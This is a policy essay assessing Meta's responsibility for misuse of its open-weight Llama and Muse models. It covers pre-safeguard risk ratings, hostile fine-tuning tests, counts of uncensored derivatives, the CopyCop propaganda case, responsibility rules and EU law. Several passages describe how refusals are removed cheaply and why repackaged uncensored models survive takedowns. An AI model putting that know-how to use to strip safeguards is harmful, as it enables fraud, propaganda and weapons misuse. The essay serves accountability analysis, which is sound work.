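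The missing test might not have changed Meta's decision to release. Meta included Llama 4 Maverick, the larger of the two models it had released openly the year before, when it tested Muse Spark in 2026. Maverick scored 26.1% on a test of practical virology, where Muse Spark scored 49.7%, and zero on three of five tasks that required biological software. Nobody had retrained Maverick for harm, so these are not worst-case figures, but they are some evidence that a hostile fine-tuning test in April 2025 might well have ended as OpenAI's did, with a release. Skipping the test would still be a fault in Meta's conduct, as with Alder's skipped biological weapons test, but a smaller one than releasing a model that would have failed.

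### The rating before safeguards

Suppose a developer rates a new model as dangerous in chemistry, then adds refusals and a system that bans suspicious accounts, and rates the result as safe. Customers using the model on the developer's servers get the safe version. If the developer publishes the weights, the account bans don't apply to copies run elsewhere, and anyone can remove the refusals. A hostile user can then get the model that the developer rated as dangerous.

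For an open release, then, the rating before safeguards is the one that matters. Meta's ratings of Muse Spark show how far this inference holds.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, rates Muse Spark "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards and "moderate or lower" after them. Meta calls a model high risk when deploying it could substantially contribute to one of its listed scenarios for catastrophe, such as a small group with little training succeeding at work that used to need experts.

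To reach the rating, Meta used standard science benchmarks and 44 tasks that it designed with outside specialists around the obstacles an attacker would face. It ran these tasks on a helpful-only version of Muse Spark, which had not gone through alignment training. Meta counted an answer as possibly enabling an attacker if it earned at least 50% of the available points, and as likely enabling one if it earned at least 70%. The model reached the 50% mark on 10 of 15 chemical tasks, 8 of 16 biological tasks and 12 of 13 tasks about planning and carrying out an operation. Meta gives the biological share as 53% in one passage, but its own chart and scorecard show 8 of 16, or 50%.

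These numbers warrant some caution because Meta acknowledges that its experts disagreed about how to design the tasks and where to set the marks, and because an open-weight model graded all the answers, including its own. Meta concludes that it "cannot rule out" a substantial contribution by the model to a catastrophe, which is a weaker claim than that the model would make one.

Meta then describes three kinds of safeguard: refusals, measures to detect and deter persistent misuse, and monitoring of users' behaviour over time. The last two work only while Meta runs the model. Meta reports that Meta AI, its finished product, refused 98.0% of 501 dangerous biology prompts, compared with 21.2% for Kimi K2.5 and 13.3% for DeepSeek-R1, both open-weight models from China. But nobody can download Meta AI, and its score is for the whole system, not just the underlying model.

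An open release of the same model would thus have deserved at least the high rating, and probably a worse one. Meta calls its results on the 44 tasks a lower bound because the model had no documents, internet access or other tools, all of which users of an open-weight model can add. Meta also postponed fully assessing whether the model could help with novel biological weapons until a later deployment required it. For Muse Spark, at least, Meta did not test hostile fine-tuning at all, explaining that "we assume a threat model of a user without access to model weights".

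That omission was reasonable in April 2026 because Muse Spark was a closed product that users could not retrain, and Meta stated this assumption openly. It would be unreasonable only if Meta applied the same rating to an open model.

Some protections remain after a model's refusals are removed. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) credits the model's refusals in chemistry and biology partly to filtering its pretraining data. The effects of filtering stay in the weights, and Meta mentions no unfiltered version, so the helpful-only model was presumably trained on filtered data too. It was still assessed as high risk. Either the filter left in a good deal of dangerous material, or the model could work out much of what was missing. Both possibilities give reason to doubt that filtering will work as well on large models as it did on the small ones in *Deep Ignorance*.

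The inference weakens Meta's cyber rating less. Meta says it based its "moderate" rating for hacking solely on what the model could do, without counting refusals. Muse Spark solved 70% of isolated challenges but none of the ten that required a complete attack across several machines. Removing refusals would not change those results, though retraining the model on hacking might.

The same pattern continued in July, when Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* gave the updated model a high rating before mitigation and "moderate or lower" afterwards. By then Meta was also selling outside developers access to the model without releasing its weights.

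Keeping both versions closed counts in Meta's favour. Meta tested the model without refusals, found a risk it could not rule out, and released the model in a form that kept its safeguards in place. A safety record that lists only Meta's open releases would leave out this decision.

### Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open

Muse Glimmer, Meta's first open model of 2026, was far weaker than Muse Spark, so Meta judged that its framework did not cover the model. Meta assessed it anyway "as a matter of prudence" and rated it "moderate or lower" in all three areas. Meta inferred the cyber rating from Muse Spark's, which is fair to the extent that Muse Spark's rating did not depend on refusals. The chemical and biological rating came from testing Glimmer itself, which scored 37.0% on the virology test, below Google's similar-sized Gemma 4 at 43.5% and well below Muse Spark.

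The scores on Glimmer's card also need to be read according to why they are low. A capability score can be low because the model lacks the knowledge, and that remains true after somebody removes its refusals, whereas a misuse score that is low only because the model declines will rise. Meta's strongest argument for releasing Glimmer openly is therefore the low virology score, and the model's refusals add almost nothing to it.

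Muse Spark Open is harder to judge. It is far larger than Glimmer, and Meta calls it the most powerful open-weight model released by an American company. Meta gave it extra safety training, and Mint (2026) reports that it also passed release criteria Meta derived from its scaling framework.

"Extra safety training" could mean more training to refuse. This would help honest developers and make the model harder to trick with a clever prompt, but someone modifying the model would remove it along with the rest of the refusal training. It could also mean training the model to resist tampering, which might delay modification if it works better than the methods that researchers defeated in 2024. Or it could mean training the model to lose dangerous knowledge. Only this last kind would lower the rating that counts for an open release, and even then someone might teach the knowledge back.

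The high risk rating of Meta's closed Muse Spark models does not necessarily apply to Muse Spark Open. Meta may have filtered its data differently or trained it separately, and could have decided against release if the model had failed its criteria. But passing those criteria would not by itself show that the release was safe. If Meta reached a moderate rating by counting refusals, that rating would not apply to the versions hostile users run after fine-tuning the refusals away.

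The preparedness report that Meta promises for its frontier releases is the place to look for the answer. It should give the chemical and biological rating of a version with no refusals, say whether Meta retrained that version for harm and for how long, and include tests with internet access and biological software. It should also cover novel biological weapons, because Meta left that assessment for a later deployment and cannot take back an open release. By October 2026, Meta had known for three years that refusals could be removed cheaply and had had more than a year to study OpenAI's method. If it did not run a hostile fine-tuning test on Muse Spark Open, that is a much clearer shortfall than for any Llama model.

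No developer has a safeguard that reliably survives in open weights, so Meta's defenders can say that Meta checks capability first and keeps the riskiest models closed. This is a good answer for Muse Glimmer, and it fits how Meta handled Muse Spark. For Muse Spark Open, it works only if Meta checked what the model could do without its refusals.

### Harms that a better test would not have stopped

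Tests for catastrophic risk have little to do with the misuse that people have traced to Llama. Meta could not have filtered out the ability to rewrite news articles, which the propaganda network mainly relied on, without ruining the model for everyone else. If Meta had tested Llama 3 by fine-tuning it for misuse, it would have learned only that the model could write misleading articles when asked, which it already knew.

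Fraud is similar, because writing a scam letter takes the same skills as writing an honest one. Malware is a little different, since some hacking knowledge is specialised enough to filter out, but most of what a criminal wants from a coding model is ordinary programming.

Prevention looks most promising for sexual content involving children, because a developer can keep much of the relevant material out of the training data. Meta reported some such filtering for Llama 4. Someone assessing a derivative of that model should ask how thorough the filtering was and whether Meta checked what the model would produce once its refusals were removed.

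Meta has published less about these everyday harms than about weapons. It says it tested Muse Spark before and after adding protections, and checked the model against its long-standing policies on violence, child safety and crime as well as for catastrophic risks. It did not publish figures for the policy tests, so outsiders cannot compare how the model behaved with and without its protections on the kinds of request that have caused most of the trouble with Llama.

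Meta could foresee at every release that people would use Llama for propaganda and ordinary fraud, but it had no technical means of preventing this in a model that anyone could alter. Its only option was to withhold the weights, and whether that would have protected anyone depends on what other models propagandists and fraudsters could have downloaded.

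## Asking whether the harm would have happened without Llama

Nobody can observe what propagandists and fraudsters would have done without Llama's weights, but a record-keeper can estimate a release's marginal risk, meaning how much harm it added. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a method for doing this. One of its 25 co-authors worked at Meta, but the method favours neither side.

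### Six steps

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their method from computer security, where analysts describe an attack in detail before arguing about how dangerous it is. The case of the gang that retrained Alder's model to cheat pensioners shows how the method's steps work.

1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. "Fraud" is too broad. "Four people use stolen correspondence to write convincing letters to pensioners" is narrow enough to examine.
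2. Work out how much of this harm happens without open-weight models. Gangs wrote such letters long before language models existed.
3. List the defences already in place. A bank that delays large transfers protects a pensioner equally well whether a person or a model wrote the letter.
4. Look for evidence of what the model added. It isn't enough that Alder's model can write a scam letter, because the gang can too. Better evidence would be that the gang sent ten times as many letters once it had the model, or began writing in a language that none of its members speaks.
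5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition. If the extra letters all ask for the same kind of transfer, banks may be able to adapt quickly.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties. Here the main assumption might be that the gang could not have got a similar model elsewhere.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. None of the six could show by itself that open-weight models had increased the risk, though being incomplete did not make them wrong.

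"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" assesses the marginal risk of open models for two harms. It rates the risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. It rates the risk considerable for faked sexual images of real people, because anyone could tune an open image model to depict a particular person, the software ran on an ordinary laptop, and people had already been harmed. The second finding is about image generators, so it can't be held against Llama. The first is about the models of February 2024 and may not hold for much stronger ones.

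Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not weigh a release's benefits against its risks and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. It also does not show whether a developer was careful, since a model released without any testing may turn out to add little risk.

### Without which Llama?

"Without Llama" can mean that Meta published nothing, sold access to Llama from its own servers, or released the same model a year later. Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with any of these, if the analyst says which one and examines the defences in that scenario too. A closed Llama would not have been perfectly safe either, as the experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo showed.

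Meta's weapons tests measured how much Llama helped people compared with using only the internet. A defender of Meta could fairly ask for a comparison with Mistral's or Alibaba's models too, which would usually show a smaller benefit from Llama.

The baseline should be the tools available on the day of release, so Meta cannot defend Llama 2 by pointing to a Qwen model from 2025.

Meta's earlier models should not count as tools a misuser could have used instead, either. Llama 3.1 came out three months after Llama 3 and probably gave propagandists very little that Llama 3 had not. If earlier models counted, each Llama release would make the next look safer, and Meta could build up a large total risk in steps that were each too small to matter. Assessors can avoid this by judging the series together or by leaving Meta's own models out of the comparison.

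### Counting uncensored models

Several researchers have counted uncensored models, which gives some idea of what a person could use instead of Llama. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the AI security company 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Its researchers used keywords in English, Chinese and Japanese, looked through the accounts of known producers, and had OpenAI's GPT-5 sort the 17,727 results.

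GPT-5 rejected about 30% of the search results as false matches. It classed 3,471 of the rest as original uncensored models and 8,164 as repackaged copies, which other people had usually compressed to run on ordinary computers. The remaining few hundred were merged models and harmful datasets.

The researchers also searched GitHub, where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that used or recommended an uncensored model. They classed 411 of these (25%) as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

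All these figures come from a single pass by one language model, GPT-5. 10a Labs did not check a sample by hand or measure how often the model was wrong, so the exact numbers are less certain than their precision suggests. The search also missed private repositories and Chinese hosting sites. The broad "malicious" category covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could include erotic fiction for adults. An application on GitHub shows that somebody wrote a program, but it doesn't show that anyone was hurt.

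Other counts are of a similar size. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Bahrad Sokhansanj found 8,608 uncensored repositories on Hugging Face by September 2025, with 43.1 million recorded downloads. By comparison, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a single ordinary model, had 38.4 million. Downloads overstate the number of users, because one person may download the same model many times. Lin and colleagues, who earlier studied criminal services in *Malla*, identified about 11,000 uncensored models in a 2025 paper, according to 10a Labs' summary. They used machine learning to extend a small set of known examples, so their total depends on how accurately the system recognised other uncensored models.

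The maker of Heretic, a free program that automates refusal removal, reportedly claims 3,500 variants and 13 million downloads. These figures should be treated as unverified until he shows how he counted. 10a Labs' figures imply that people had used Heretic for roughly 800 original models by early March 2026, a little over half of the 1,500 or so published after its release. The 3,500 figure could still be right if it includes repackaged copies or later months.

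Adding these totals would count much of the same material more than once, because they cover overlapping periods on the same website.

### What Llama's share can show

10a Labs traced 57% of the uncensored models to developers in Western countries and 38% to developers in China. Among models whose base the researchers could identify, Llama was the base for 52% of the Western ones and Qwen for 80% of the Chinese ones. Llama and Qwen therefore each account for about 30% of all the uncensored models (0.52 × 0.57 and 0.80 × 0.38). These shares are approximate because some models had no identifiable base.

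Sokhansanj's figures give Llama a much larger share, though one that was falling.

| Count | Period | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | To the end of February 2025 | 65.7% | 16.6% |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | March to early September 2025 | 45.0% | 32.1% |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | About 30% | About 30% |

Part of the difference comes from the dates, because 10a Labs' period includes more of the months when Qwen was popular. Another part may come from Sokhansanj's method, which assigned models to families by their names, tags and technical descriptions. Some developers have trained their own models to Llama's published design without using Meta's weights, and a count based on tags could list those models under Llama. A quoted share therefore needs a date and source, and it is no longer safe to say that most uncensored models are Llamas.

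Even a precise share would be weak evidence about Meta's conduct, since people alter the models they already use. 10a Labs attributes Qwen's rise to its wide availability, not to any preference for Chinese models, and the same must be true of Llama's earlier lead. To show that Llama was unusually easy to misuse, a critic would need to compare the proportion of all Llama derivatives that were uncensored with the proportion for Qwen or Mistral, and neither study reports these figures.

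A 30% share of the uncensored models doesn't imply a 30% share of the harm, either. One model used by a well-funded propaganda network may do more damage than a thousand that hobbyists try once. The number of models available also poorly predicts which ones people use. Dolphin models run 30% of the applications that 10a Labs found, largely because Ollama offers Dolphin ready to install. Not all of those applications use Llama, because Hartford and colleagues have built Dolphin versions of several companies' models. For example, one developer's pair of hacking tools runs on a Dolphin version of Mixtral, a model by the French company Mistral.

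The shares are more useful as evidence about substitutes. Only 1% of new uncensored models were built on Chinese base models in the first quarter of 2024. That share reached 55% in the second quarter of 2025 and has since stayed between 43% and 51%. Someone who couldn't get a Llama in 2026 had thousands of other uncensored models to choose from. In early 2024 they could have turned to Mistral, but they had far fewer options.

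### Why removed models stay available

Each original uncensored model has an average of 2.4 repackaged copies on Hugging Face, according to 10a Labs, but the number varies widely. One producer, huihui-ai, published 192 originals, which other people turned into about 1,800 copies. The copies come in formats for different programs and sit in different people's accounts, and some models are also in Ollama's separate library. If Hugging Face removes an original, the copies stay up until somebody finds and removes them too. A takedown request from Meta that named only the original would therefore have done little more than make the model slightly harder to find.

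Repackaging also makes most of these models usable. A model with many billions of parameters may not fit on a home computer unless it is compressed, which loses some quality. 10a Labs found that new applications on GitHub rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began before Heretic appeared, while Ollama was making compressed models easy to install. So the people who made uncensored models convenient may have contributed more to their use than the people who removed the refusals.

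Three accounts made 52% of these repackaged copies, and the largest, mradermacher, takes requests from the public. Hugging Face could reduce the supply far more by setting rules for those accounts than by pursuing the thousand or so producers, most of whom published a single model. Meta could have asked Hugging Face to set such rules for Llama models, a modest request with a real chance of helping, at least against casual users.

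It would not have recalled anything. The second-largest repackager, Triangle104, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. The researchers write that the 936 copies Triangle104 had published persist elsewhere, but they don't say how many they found.

### CopyCop before and after Llama

The propaganda network CopyCop is a good case for the six steps because, within about a year, it operated without AI, with a closed model, and with a self-hosted model that was probably a Llama 3 derivative. Investigators can compare what it did under each setup.

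Until September 2023, DC Weekly, a fake American news site linked to Dougan, mostly copied articles from other outlets and changed a few words. For *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected the 22,889 articles the site published between April and November. They found that around 20 September it began publishing rewritten articles, one of which contained a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Once it adopted AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period beforehand and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the newer articles no less persuasive.

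Wack and colleagues studied only one site, and they caution that other things may have changed there at the same time. The note is also only weak evidence of which model the site used. But Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) reached a similar conclusion about the wider network, reporting many signs that it was "very likely" using OpenAI's models. The network had published more than 19,000 articles, not counting DC Weekly's, by March 2024, the month before Meta released Llama 3.

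The network could therefore produce slanted articles in bulk before Llama 3 existed, and OpenAI's refusals had not stopped it. Its operators had told a model to rewrite French news from a conservative standpoint hostile to President Macron's policies, and the model did so. Legitimate opinion writing often has this kind of political slant, so a model that refused every such request would be useless to many honest people.

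Moving to its own server does not seem to have improved the network's writing. In its 2025 report, Recorded Future described the network's methods as broadly unchanged and judged that local uncensored models probably constrained it. Removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, which may explain the formatting problems in the leaked passages. One story about a planned Russian attack on Ukraine ended with a note from the model that its rewrite aimed to be clear and concise.

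These errors don't prove that the switch made things worse. When the network used OpenAI's models, its operators left their instructions in more than 90 articles on a single site. Nobody has compared how often mistakes appeared before and after the switch. In June 2024, Recorded Future (2024) was already finding fewer traces of AI in the articles, and took this as a sign that the operators were trying to hide their use of it.

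Recorded Future's *Inside the CopyCop Playbook*, a short summary for general readers, describes the network's models as fine-tuned on Russian state media. If that is true, this assessment would change, because open weights would have allowed the operators to build a model that suited them better than an ordinary commercial one. But the full report says only that Dougan asked for such articles, and a record-keeper should follow the full report until somebody shows that the training happened.

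### What Llama gave the network

The network's clearest gain was independence. No outside company can switch off a model on a server in Moscow the way OpenAI can close an account. Dougan's sites had already had trouble accessing Western AI systems. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere* describes the server as a way to avoid foreign web hosts, not AI companies, but the motive is similar.

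Running its own model also gave the network privacy. OpenAI saw the code for the Chinese surveillance tool, but no company sees what the network asks its model to write, so investigators have to rely on passages left in articles by mistake. This is a drawback of open weights, even if the articles are no better than before.

Many other models could have given Dougan the same independence and privacy. Mistral and Google had both published open-weight models by February 2024. Recorded Future suspects he used two Llama derivatives, one of which was the Llama 3 version of Hartford's Dolphin. Hartford had already released a similar model, Dolphin 2.6, built on Mixtral. If Meta had never released Llama 3, Dougan could probably have used the Mixtral version instead.

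If he had found no model, the network could have gone back to copying articles. DC Weekly's earlier output suggests that it might then have published a little under half as much, though this is a rough guess from one site. AI as a whole may therefore have doubled the filler on the network's sites, and Llama probably contributed a small part of that increase.

A safety record should therefore include the finding that open weights helped CopyCop escape control by providers, and note that nobody has shown the network needed Llama 3 to do so. That finding is weaker than Meta's critics would like, but Meta did publish a model that let a sanctioned propaganda operation work without supervision.

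### "They would have used something else"

For CopyCop the substitution argument is quite persuasive. It is weaker as a general defence of Meta.

The argument that the harm would have happened anyway is strongest for ordinary misuse in 2025 and 2026, when uncensored Qwen models were widely available. It is much weaker for Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023. The first LLaMA was already circulating then, but only because somebody had leaked Meta's weights, and Mistral's first open model was still months away. Other developers had published open models, but Llama 2 soon became the usual starting point for derivatives. Meta may also have helped create the substitutes for its models, since people now run Qwen and Mistral models at home with llama.cpp, which a volunteer first wrote to run LLaMA.

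Meta had the least warning that refusals could be removed cheaply when it released Llama 2 in 2023, which is also when its release probably added the most to what people could do. By the time it released Llama 4 in 2025, it had ample warning, but the release made little difference to propaganda and fraud because substitutes were available. Criticism that combines Meta's foresight in 2025 with the impact of its 2023 release fits neither release.

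Another reply is that every developer could use the same excuse. Meta can point to Alibaba and Mistral, and they can point to Meta. Each may be right that its own model made little difference, even though the models together made uncensored AI available to anyone. Similarly, if ten factories each release a little waste into a river, and the waste from any eight would be enough to kill the fish, no single factory's waste is necessary, but together the factories kill the fish.

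The reply leaves open whether Llama's marginal effect was small, but a small effect cannot clear a developer of carelessness, because the same reasoning would clear every developer. A record-keeper who accepts the argument for Meta has to accept it for Alibaba too, and has to judge each company by the alternatives that existed when it released its model.

A last reply is that an open model's marginal risk can rise after release. The developer cannot revoke existing copies, so its estimate of marginal risk must cover the whole time people keep the files. If every developer adopted a tamper-resistant safeguard in 2027, uncensored versions of Llama 3 would still work, and they would then have far fewer substitutes.

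How much this matters depends on the harm. A small model from 2024 loses its value for hacking as stronger models appear and software makers fix old flaws, but for many years it will still be good enough to rewrite news articles.

The substitution argument is least certain for the strongest open releases. For some dangerous tasks, there may be no other downloadable model as good as Muse Spark Open, depending partly on how good the best Chinese models are. Meta could settle much of this by publishing a comparison with the strongest open-weight models from any country on the day of release, with refusals removed from all of them. OpenAI did something close to this for gpt-oss.

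## Choosing a rule for dividing responsibility

Deciding what to count against Meta's safety record requires a rule for dividing responsibility, even for someone who knows what Meta foresaw, what it could have prevented and roughly how much a release contributed to misuse. People who argue about Llama mostly rely on one of five rules, often without stating it.

### Five rules

| Rule | What counts against the original developer | What a record-keeper has to establish |
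|---|---|---|
| Modifier rule | Nothing, because whoever altered the weights answers alone | That somebody else altered them |
| Downstream rule | Every harm done with the model or any derivative | That the harm involved the model |
| Promise rule | Only promises that the developer broke | What it promised and what it did |
| Release rule | The decision to publish the weights, if the developer neglected a precaution against a foreseeable harm | What people knew and could do on the release date |
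| Added-harm rule | A share of the harm, in proportion to what the release added | What would have happened without the release |

Two versions of Alder's story show how the rules differ. In both, Alder has promised nothing about fraud, and a gang retrains Alder's model on stolen correspondence and takes €300,000 from pensioners. In the first, Alder retrained the model for fraud before release and found that it wrote scam letters no better than models people could download elsewhere. In the second, Alder published the model without checking.

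Anyone comparing developers would put more trust in the Alder that checked. Yet both Alders have a clean record under the modifier rule and the promise rule, and each is responsible for the full €300,000 under the downstream rule. Under the added-harm rule, they have the same share of responsibility because the model is the same. Their records differ only under the release rule, where the Alder that didn't check has a small shortfall. It is small because the test would have supported the release.

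### Does a later crime clear the developer?

Supporters of the modifier rule point out that the gang chose to commit fraud and nobody at Alder did. Lawyers have long treated a later person's free and deliberate act as breaking the chain of causation. This works well when the earlier party had no reason to expect the act, but badly when the earlier party should have guarded against that very act. If a hotel clerk gives a room key to any stranger who asks, and a burglar uses it to rob a guest, American courts generally let the guest sue the hotel, because the risk of burglary is what made handing out the key careless. Meta is in a similar position because it predicted misuse in its developer guides.

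The hotel example also shows that blaming one party more doesn't mean blaming another less. The burglar deserves his full sentence even if the clerk was careless, and the clerk is still to blame for being careless. Only the guest's loss has to be divided, because she should recover it only once. Arguments about Llama often treat blame as if it had to be divided too, so that every point against the propaganda network seems to help Meta. A safety record doesn't award compensation, so it can list the network as fully responsible for deceiving its readers and also list a shortfall by Meta, if the evidence supports one.

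Under the release rule, a harm must be foreseeable to count against a developer, and the developer must also have neglected a precaution that was available and worth taking. A carmaker can foresee that robbers will escape in its cars, but people don't count the robberies against its safety record. If foreseeability were enough, the release rule would become the downstream rule. The rewriting of news articles therefore counts little against Meta under the release rule, since Meta had no technical way to stop it, even though it could foresee it.

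### Control, benefit and irreversibility

The downstream rule is simple, and it gives developers the strongest reason to think about everything that might follow from a release. Outsiders can also apply it without finding out what happened inside the company. But it would rank developers largely by popularity, because a model that nobody downloads causes no harm. A careless developer with no users would rank above a careful one with millions.

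The rule also makes it hard to leave out benefits. If Meta gets credit for what hospitals do with Meditron, a good enough medical model could cancel out a propaganda campaign. The result might describe Llama's total effect on the world, but not how careful Meta was. The release rule handles benefits better. A developer may reasonably accept some risk because it expects a model to do a lot of good, but that expectation doesn't excuse skipping a test, because testing would only delay the hospitals' use of the model.

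Both camps appeal to control, but at different times. Under the release rule, Meta is judged on what it did before it published the weights, when it had control. Nobody can undo an open release, so it may be reasonable to expect precautions beforehand that would be optional for a hosted model.

It is also unfair to blame Meta for failing to recall Llama 3, because the release was irreversible. Meta could still make some decisions afterwards, such as whether to request takedowns, so a sensible version of the release rule also covers those decisions, each judged by what Meta knew at the time.

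### Why broken promises and shares are not enough

The promise rule leaves the least room for hindsight, because the record-keeper only has to compare an existing promise with the company's conduct. It is the right rule for a commitment record, but used alone it would reward companies for promising nothing. Suppose Alder promises eight tests and completes seven, while its rival Birch promises nothing and tests nothing. Alder would have a breach on its record and Birch would have a clean one, so other companies would learn to promise less.

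The added-harm rule sounds fairest, but it is hard to divide responsibility "in proportion" to the harm each party added. If either the gang or the model had been missing, the pensioners would have kept their €300,000, so each party added all of the harm, and the two shares total €600,000.

The Shapley value, a method from economics, avoids this problem. The calculation goes through every order in which the parties could arrive one at a time, assigns the whole harm in each order to the party whose arrival makes it possible, and averages the results. With only the gang and Alder, there are two orders, and each party makes the harm possible in one of them, so each bears €150,000. If Birch has also published a model that would have served the gang equally well, there are six orders. The gang's arrival makes the harm possible in four, Alder's in one and Birch's in one, so the gang bears €200,000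 and the two developers €50,000 each.

This calculation has an advantage over asking what would have happened without Alder, since neither Alder nor Birch can escape responsibility by pointing to the other. But Alder's share fell by two thirds when Birch published a model, although Alder did nothing different, and the share is the same whether or not Alder tested. The calculation measures how much a party contributed to a harm, not how careful it was. Outside invented examples, nobody has the numbers needed to do it.

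The release rule is therefore the best basis for judging whether Meta fell short. The promise rule still determines what counts as a breach, and an estimate of marginal risk helps show how much a shortfall mattered. The release rule's weakness is that it needs the most judgment, because fair-minded people can disagree about what a careful developer would have done in April 2024. Laws and official guidance can narrow that disagreement by showing what governments and industry bodies considered reasonable, and when.

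### The EU's one-third threshold

The EU's AI Act requires the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model to document it and have a copyright policy, among other duties. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm to things like public health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act does not settle when somebody who modifies a model also becomes a provider. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2025) said this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that trained the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate how much computing that was, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ otherwise.

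Removing a model's refusals takes far less computation than the thresholds in the guidelines. Dmitrii Volkov removed them from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 in thirty minutes on one processor. A fast AI processor performs at most roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the job took no more than about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations. The lowest threshold, about 3.3 × 10²², is more than 16,000 times higher.

Someone could therefore make a powerful open-weight model comply with every request without becoming its provider. This is arguable, because the one-third test is only indicative and removing refusals might change systemic risk substantially. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only "in exceptional circumstances", when they exceed the one-third threshold. It also says that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the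 Act authoritatively.

One of the Commission's reasons for making a large-scale modifier assess systemic risk is that the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such an extensive change will affect that risk. The Commission did not base the threshold on a belief that small modifications are harmless, and its reasoning does not cover a thirty-minute edit that researchers have described publicly since 2024. The guidelines don't specify who is responsible for the risks of small modifications, but their logic, much like the release rule, leaves those risks with the original provider, which has to keep assessing its model for as long as the model is in use.

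In its guidelines, the Commission also suggests looking at who controls the weights when it is unclear who modified a model, and gives fine-tuning through a developer's own interface as an example. OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3.5 Turbo when it sold fine-tuning access, so it might count as the one that modified the model. Under this approach, a company that sells fine-tuning access could bear more responsibility than a company that publishes weights.

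These duties do not yet fully apply to Llama. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market by 2 August 2025, which includes every Llama model. Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open both came out after 2 August 2026, when the Commission began enforcing the duties with fines.

Their licences also matter because free and open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. The Commission denies this exemption to models whose licences restrict use above a certain number of users, as Llama's does, or require separate commercial agreements, as Muse Spark Open's reportedly does for some businesses. But it accepts specific, proportionate restrictions on uses that seriously threaten public safety, security or fundamental rights. Meta could therefore have forbidden the most dangerous uses of Muse Glimmer without necessarily losing the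 exemption, although it would have needed a licence other than Apache 2.0.

### What the EU's Code of Practice expects of open releases

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is a voluntary code, written by independent experts, that providers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers only models with systemic risk and treats later modification as the original developer's concern. Signatories promise safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", taking into account how they release the model. A developer of an open-weight model can hardly meet this standard with refusals alone. It would have to filter the training data, hold the weights back at first, or show that the risk is acceptable even without the refusals.

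Signatories also report to the EU's AI Office how a model's risk with safeguards compares with its risk once testers have drawn out everything it can do. They give some outside evaluators the version with the fewest safeguards. Meta's published accounts of its Llama testing show no sign of either practice.

The duties continue after release. Samwald and colleagues list watching software repositories and collecting information on breaches of a model's use restrictions among the ways to monitor a model. Signatories also commit to making it easier for downstream modifiers and others to report serious incidents. The feedback tools and reporting addresses that Meta described to the British government in 2023 would meet only part of these duties.

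One exemption in the code is based on marginal risk. Signatories need not protect a model's weights from theft if a more capable model is already available to download.

PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported that Meta refused to sign the code, so it made none of these promises and cannot breach them. Refusing is not a safety failing in itself, because a provider can show compliance by other means. But the code is still evidence of what a careful developer should do, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that it might shape expectations outside Europe as a minimum standard of practice. The code appeared in July 2025, three months after Llama 4, so it is relevant to the Muse releases but not to any Llama model.

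### Product liability and the courts

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation for defective products without proving that the maker was careless. It covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so it will matter mainly for later releases. Free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside commercial activity is exempt, so a hobbyist who gives away an uncensored derivative would probably not be liable under the directive. Meta would find the exemption harder to claim, because it releases models as part of its business and Llama's licence restricts who may use them.

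Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer. Where product-safety rules set no other threshold, a modification is substantial if it raises the risk and changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original maker's risk assessment did not foresee. Removing refusals clearly raises the risk. But if Meta's own assessment had foreseen it, the change might not count as substantial, and the modifier might not replace Meta as the manufacturer. A company could then be worse off for having foreseen the risk. Anyone judging a developer's safety record should instead credit the developer for foreseeing a problem, provided it then acted on it.

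Under the directive, a manufacturer whose defective product injures someone owes the victim full compensation even if a third party's act contributed, though it may be able to recover some of the money from that party. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of private data, but not purely financial loss, so Alder's pensioners could not use it to recover their savings.

American courts have begun to consider suits against upstream suppliers. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company and Google after her son's death. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed, including the claim that Google was liable for supplying a component of the chatbot. The parties have since agreed to settle, which leaves open whether Google was at fault. The case is a weak guide to Llama because it concerned a supplier's alleged involvement in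 one company's product, not published weights that someone had altered against the supplier's wishes.

### SB 1047 and derivatives

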